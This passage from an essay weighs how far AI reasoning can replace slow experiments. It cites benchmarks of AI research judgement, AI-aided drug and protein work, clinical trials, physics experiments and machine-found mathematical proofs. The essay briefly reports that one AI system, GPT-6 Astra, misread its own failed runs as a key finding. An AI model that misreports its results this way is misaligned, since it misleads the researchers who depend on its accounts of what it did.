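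None of these cases is as conclusive as the proofs, and stronger ones are hard to find. That may be because the data do not contain the answers, but machines are also less reliable at this work than at proofs. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best systems scored below 20 percent on a test of reproducing the results of astrophysics papers. On another test, which involved using software tools to answer questions about scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8 percent and people with doctorates scored 83.5 percent. Newer models would probably do better. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), but each task began with a working program and ended with an automatic test.

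Predicting biological structures is still the most successful use of existing data. The capsid, a shell of many proteins that doctors can use to carry gene therapies into cells, is one of the large assemblies that remained hard to predict after AlphaFold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Biologists still have to make a newly designed capsid to learn whether it reaches the right cells.

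### From hypothesis to laboratory

Jon Stokes and his colleagues at McMaster University had found a molecule that kills certain gut bacteria while sparing most others, and they wanted to know how it worked. DiffDock, a program from MIT, predicted in about 100 seconds that the molecule blocks a group of proteins the bacteria need to build their outer layer. The team then confirmed the prediction with tests, such as growing bacteria that resisted it and looking for mutations in the relevant genes. The work took about six months and $60,000. Stokes said that such studies usually take up to two years and cost around $2 million.

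Knowing where to look cut the time to roughly a quarter. Laboratory work took up nearly all of the remaining six months, and a faster prediction would not have shortened it.

Tests on cells can be fairly quick. In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported that an AI model had simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on cells. The aim was to find one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory cells, the drug together with a low dose of the signalling protein interferon increased a marker of this visibility by about 50 percent. These tests don't show whether the treatment helps people with cancer.

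Trials in patients take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. This took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. More than four years later, in June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

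Even a question about AI itself, whether radiologists who use it to read mammograms catch more cancers, required a trial. Programs had done well on hospitals' large archives of old mammograms, but an archive can't show how a radiologist will react to a program's advice, or which women sent home with a clear result will develop cancer before their next screening. Beginning in 2021, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

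Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76. Even with 106,000 women, a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Researchers would need nearly 1.2 million women, half in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it. A superintelligence might find a better measure of harm or a more sensitive scan, but it would still need about that many women if it used this measure.

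### Questions that still wait for measurements

In Hanson's 1990 example, two researchers needed only $300,000 to find out whether the neutrino's mass was above 0.1 electronvolts. The most sensitive real experiment, KATRIN in Germany, uses a 200-tonne steel chamber. In April 2025, after analysing 259 days of measurements, its team reported that the mass is below 0.45 electronvolts. Astronomers get a tighter upper limit from how galaxies cluster, but only by assuming that the standard account of the universe is correct. KATRIN's limit is still too high to show whether the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts, and a cleverer analysis of the same data would lower it only a little.

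Physicists also want to know which of the three types of neutrino is the heaviest. A detector in southern China called JUNO began taking data in August 2025. It detects about fifty particles a day from nuclear reactors some 53 kilometres away, and the team expects to need around six years of data for a reasonably confident answer. Better software can extract more information from each particle but can't increase the rate at which they arrive.

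The question of life on Mars, which Bostrom used as an example, is also unresolved. In September 2025 NASA scientists described spots in a Martian rock that either microbes or chemical reactions without life might have made. They need to study the rock in laboratories on Earth to have a good chance of telling which, but the sample is still on Mars.

Answers about ageing have been delayed partly by a lack of money. In about 2015 American researchers designed a trial called TAME to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. It would follow some 3,000 people for six years. Ten years later they were still trying to raise the money. If they had raised it at once, they might have had an answer by about 2022 without AI.

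### Whether better thinking saves experiments

Michael Anissimov had argued against Kelly that a better mind would choose better experiments and therefore need fewer. Nobody could measure this in 2013. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has now measured it in one field, AI research, by separating the choice of experiments from carrying them out. The model under test reads about a research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model, and describes an experiment. A second AI system, the same for every model tested, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then proposes its next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one powerful chip.

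Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same second system without AI advice on what to try. At least two attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

for the same quality of result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so on average it needed 17 hours of experiments to get as far as the best expert got in 40. With only eight problems the estimate is rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same saving applied to the ten-year project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, its four years of experiments would shrink to about 21 months.

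Jaffe and Sherburn also report signs of shallower progress. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. An AI system sorted 540 of the models' submissions by how new their ideas were and found that every component already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the comparison mainly shows that these problems can be solved by combining and adapting known methods. Experts were better at recognising when a result might be due to chance. The strongest began by repeating a run to see how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

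Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking can replace some experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results. It started writing down numerical predictions in advance and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, though an effect that size could be due to chance. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A researcher who can reliably predict a result need not run the experiment, so this test directly measures how far thinking can replace experiments, at least in this field.

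Biologists seldom have the kind of quick and reliable score that Jaffe and Sherburn looked for when they chose their problems. Those scores usually take less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems this too could be chance. In biology, mice differ from one another, cells behave differently in another laboratory, and a promising early sign may have nothing to do with whether patients recover. A model that seldom repeats an experiment would do badly there. But biological experiments are also slow and expensive, so the ability to avoid useless ones would be worth more than in computing if it carried over. Nobody has run the equivalent test with living cells.

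Other studies found weak judgement even in AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too little room to answer. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, and GPT-6 Astra mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

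AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder test. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed them, but the agents had tried these on poor or artificial data and quickly abandoned them. The agents had also spent less than half of their budgets. Two rejections are not much evidence, since the reviewers knew that machines had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they suggest that agents find it easier to choose the next experiment within a fixed problem than to decide when to give up on an idea.

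Models show the same weakness when they judge plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different test with a similar name, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

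### Whether experts accept the answers

In 1996 Yudkowsky compared superintelligence to solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise. The Riemann proof only partly fits this comparison, because computers verified it within a day but no person could read it. Understanding AI estimates that the proof's 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Shortly before, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend had been volunteering to translate single steps of a much easier theorem about primes.

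Mathematicians mostly accept that such proofs are correct. The Lean groups wrote that they had "full confidence" in Alpöge's result. Before the groups finished, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, had put the probability that it was correct at 98 to 99 percent, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He added that someone still had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. A person has to do this because a proof-checker can verify only that the conclusion follows, not that it means what its author intended.

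There was a related mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean code and the accompanying paper did not contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who studied the paper to understand the verified proof would have been reading a different, unverified one.

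Many mathematicians also want a proof to teach them something. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Maynard says that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page Navier-Stokes paper has been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand every argument in his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state. Impagliazzo felt uneasy about the refutation of his own hypothesis. He would have preferred a person to find it and explain how they had thought of it, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

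This gap may close quickly. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify his proof. Institutions will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the institute has not decided what to do.

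Experts can also accept a proof but dispute what it settles. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objected that the official statement of the Clay prize problem excludes the weak kind of existence the model had proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The other half of the problem, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, remains open. Many physicists have little interest in either half because they accepted the theory decades ago, when its predictions matched experiments.
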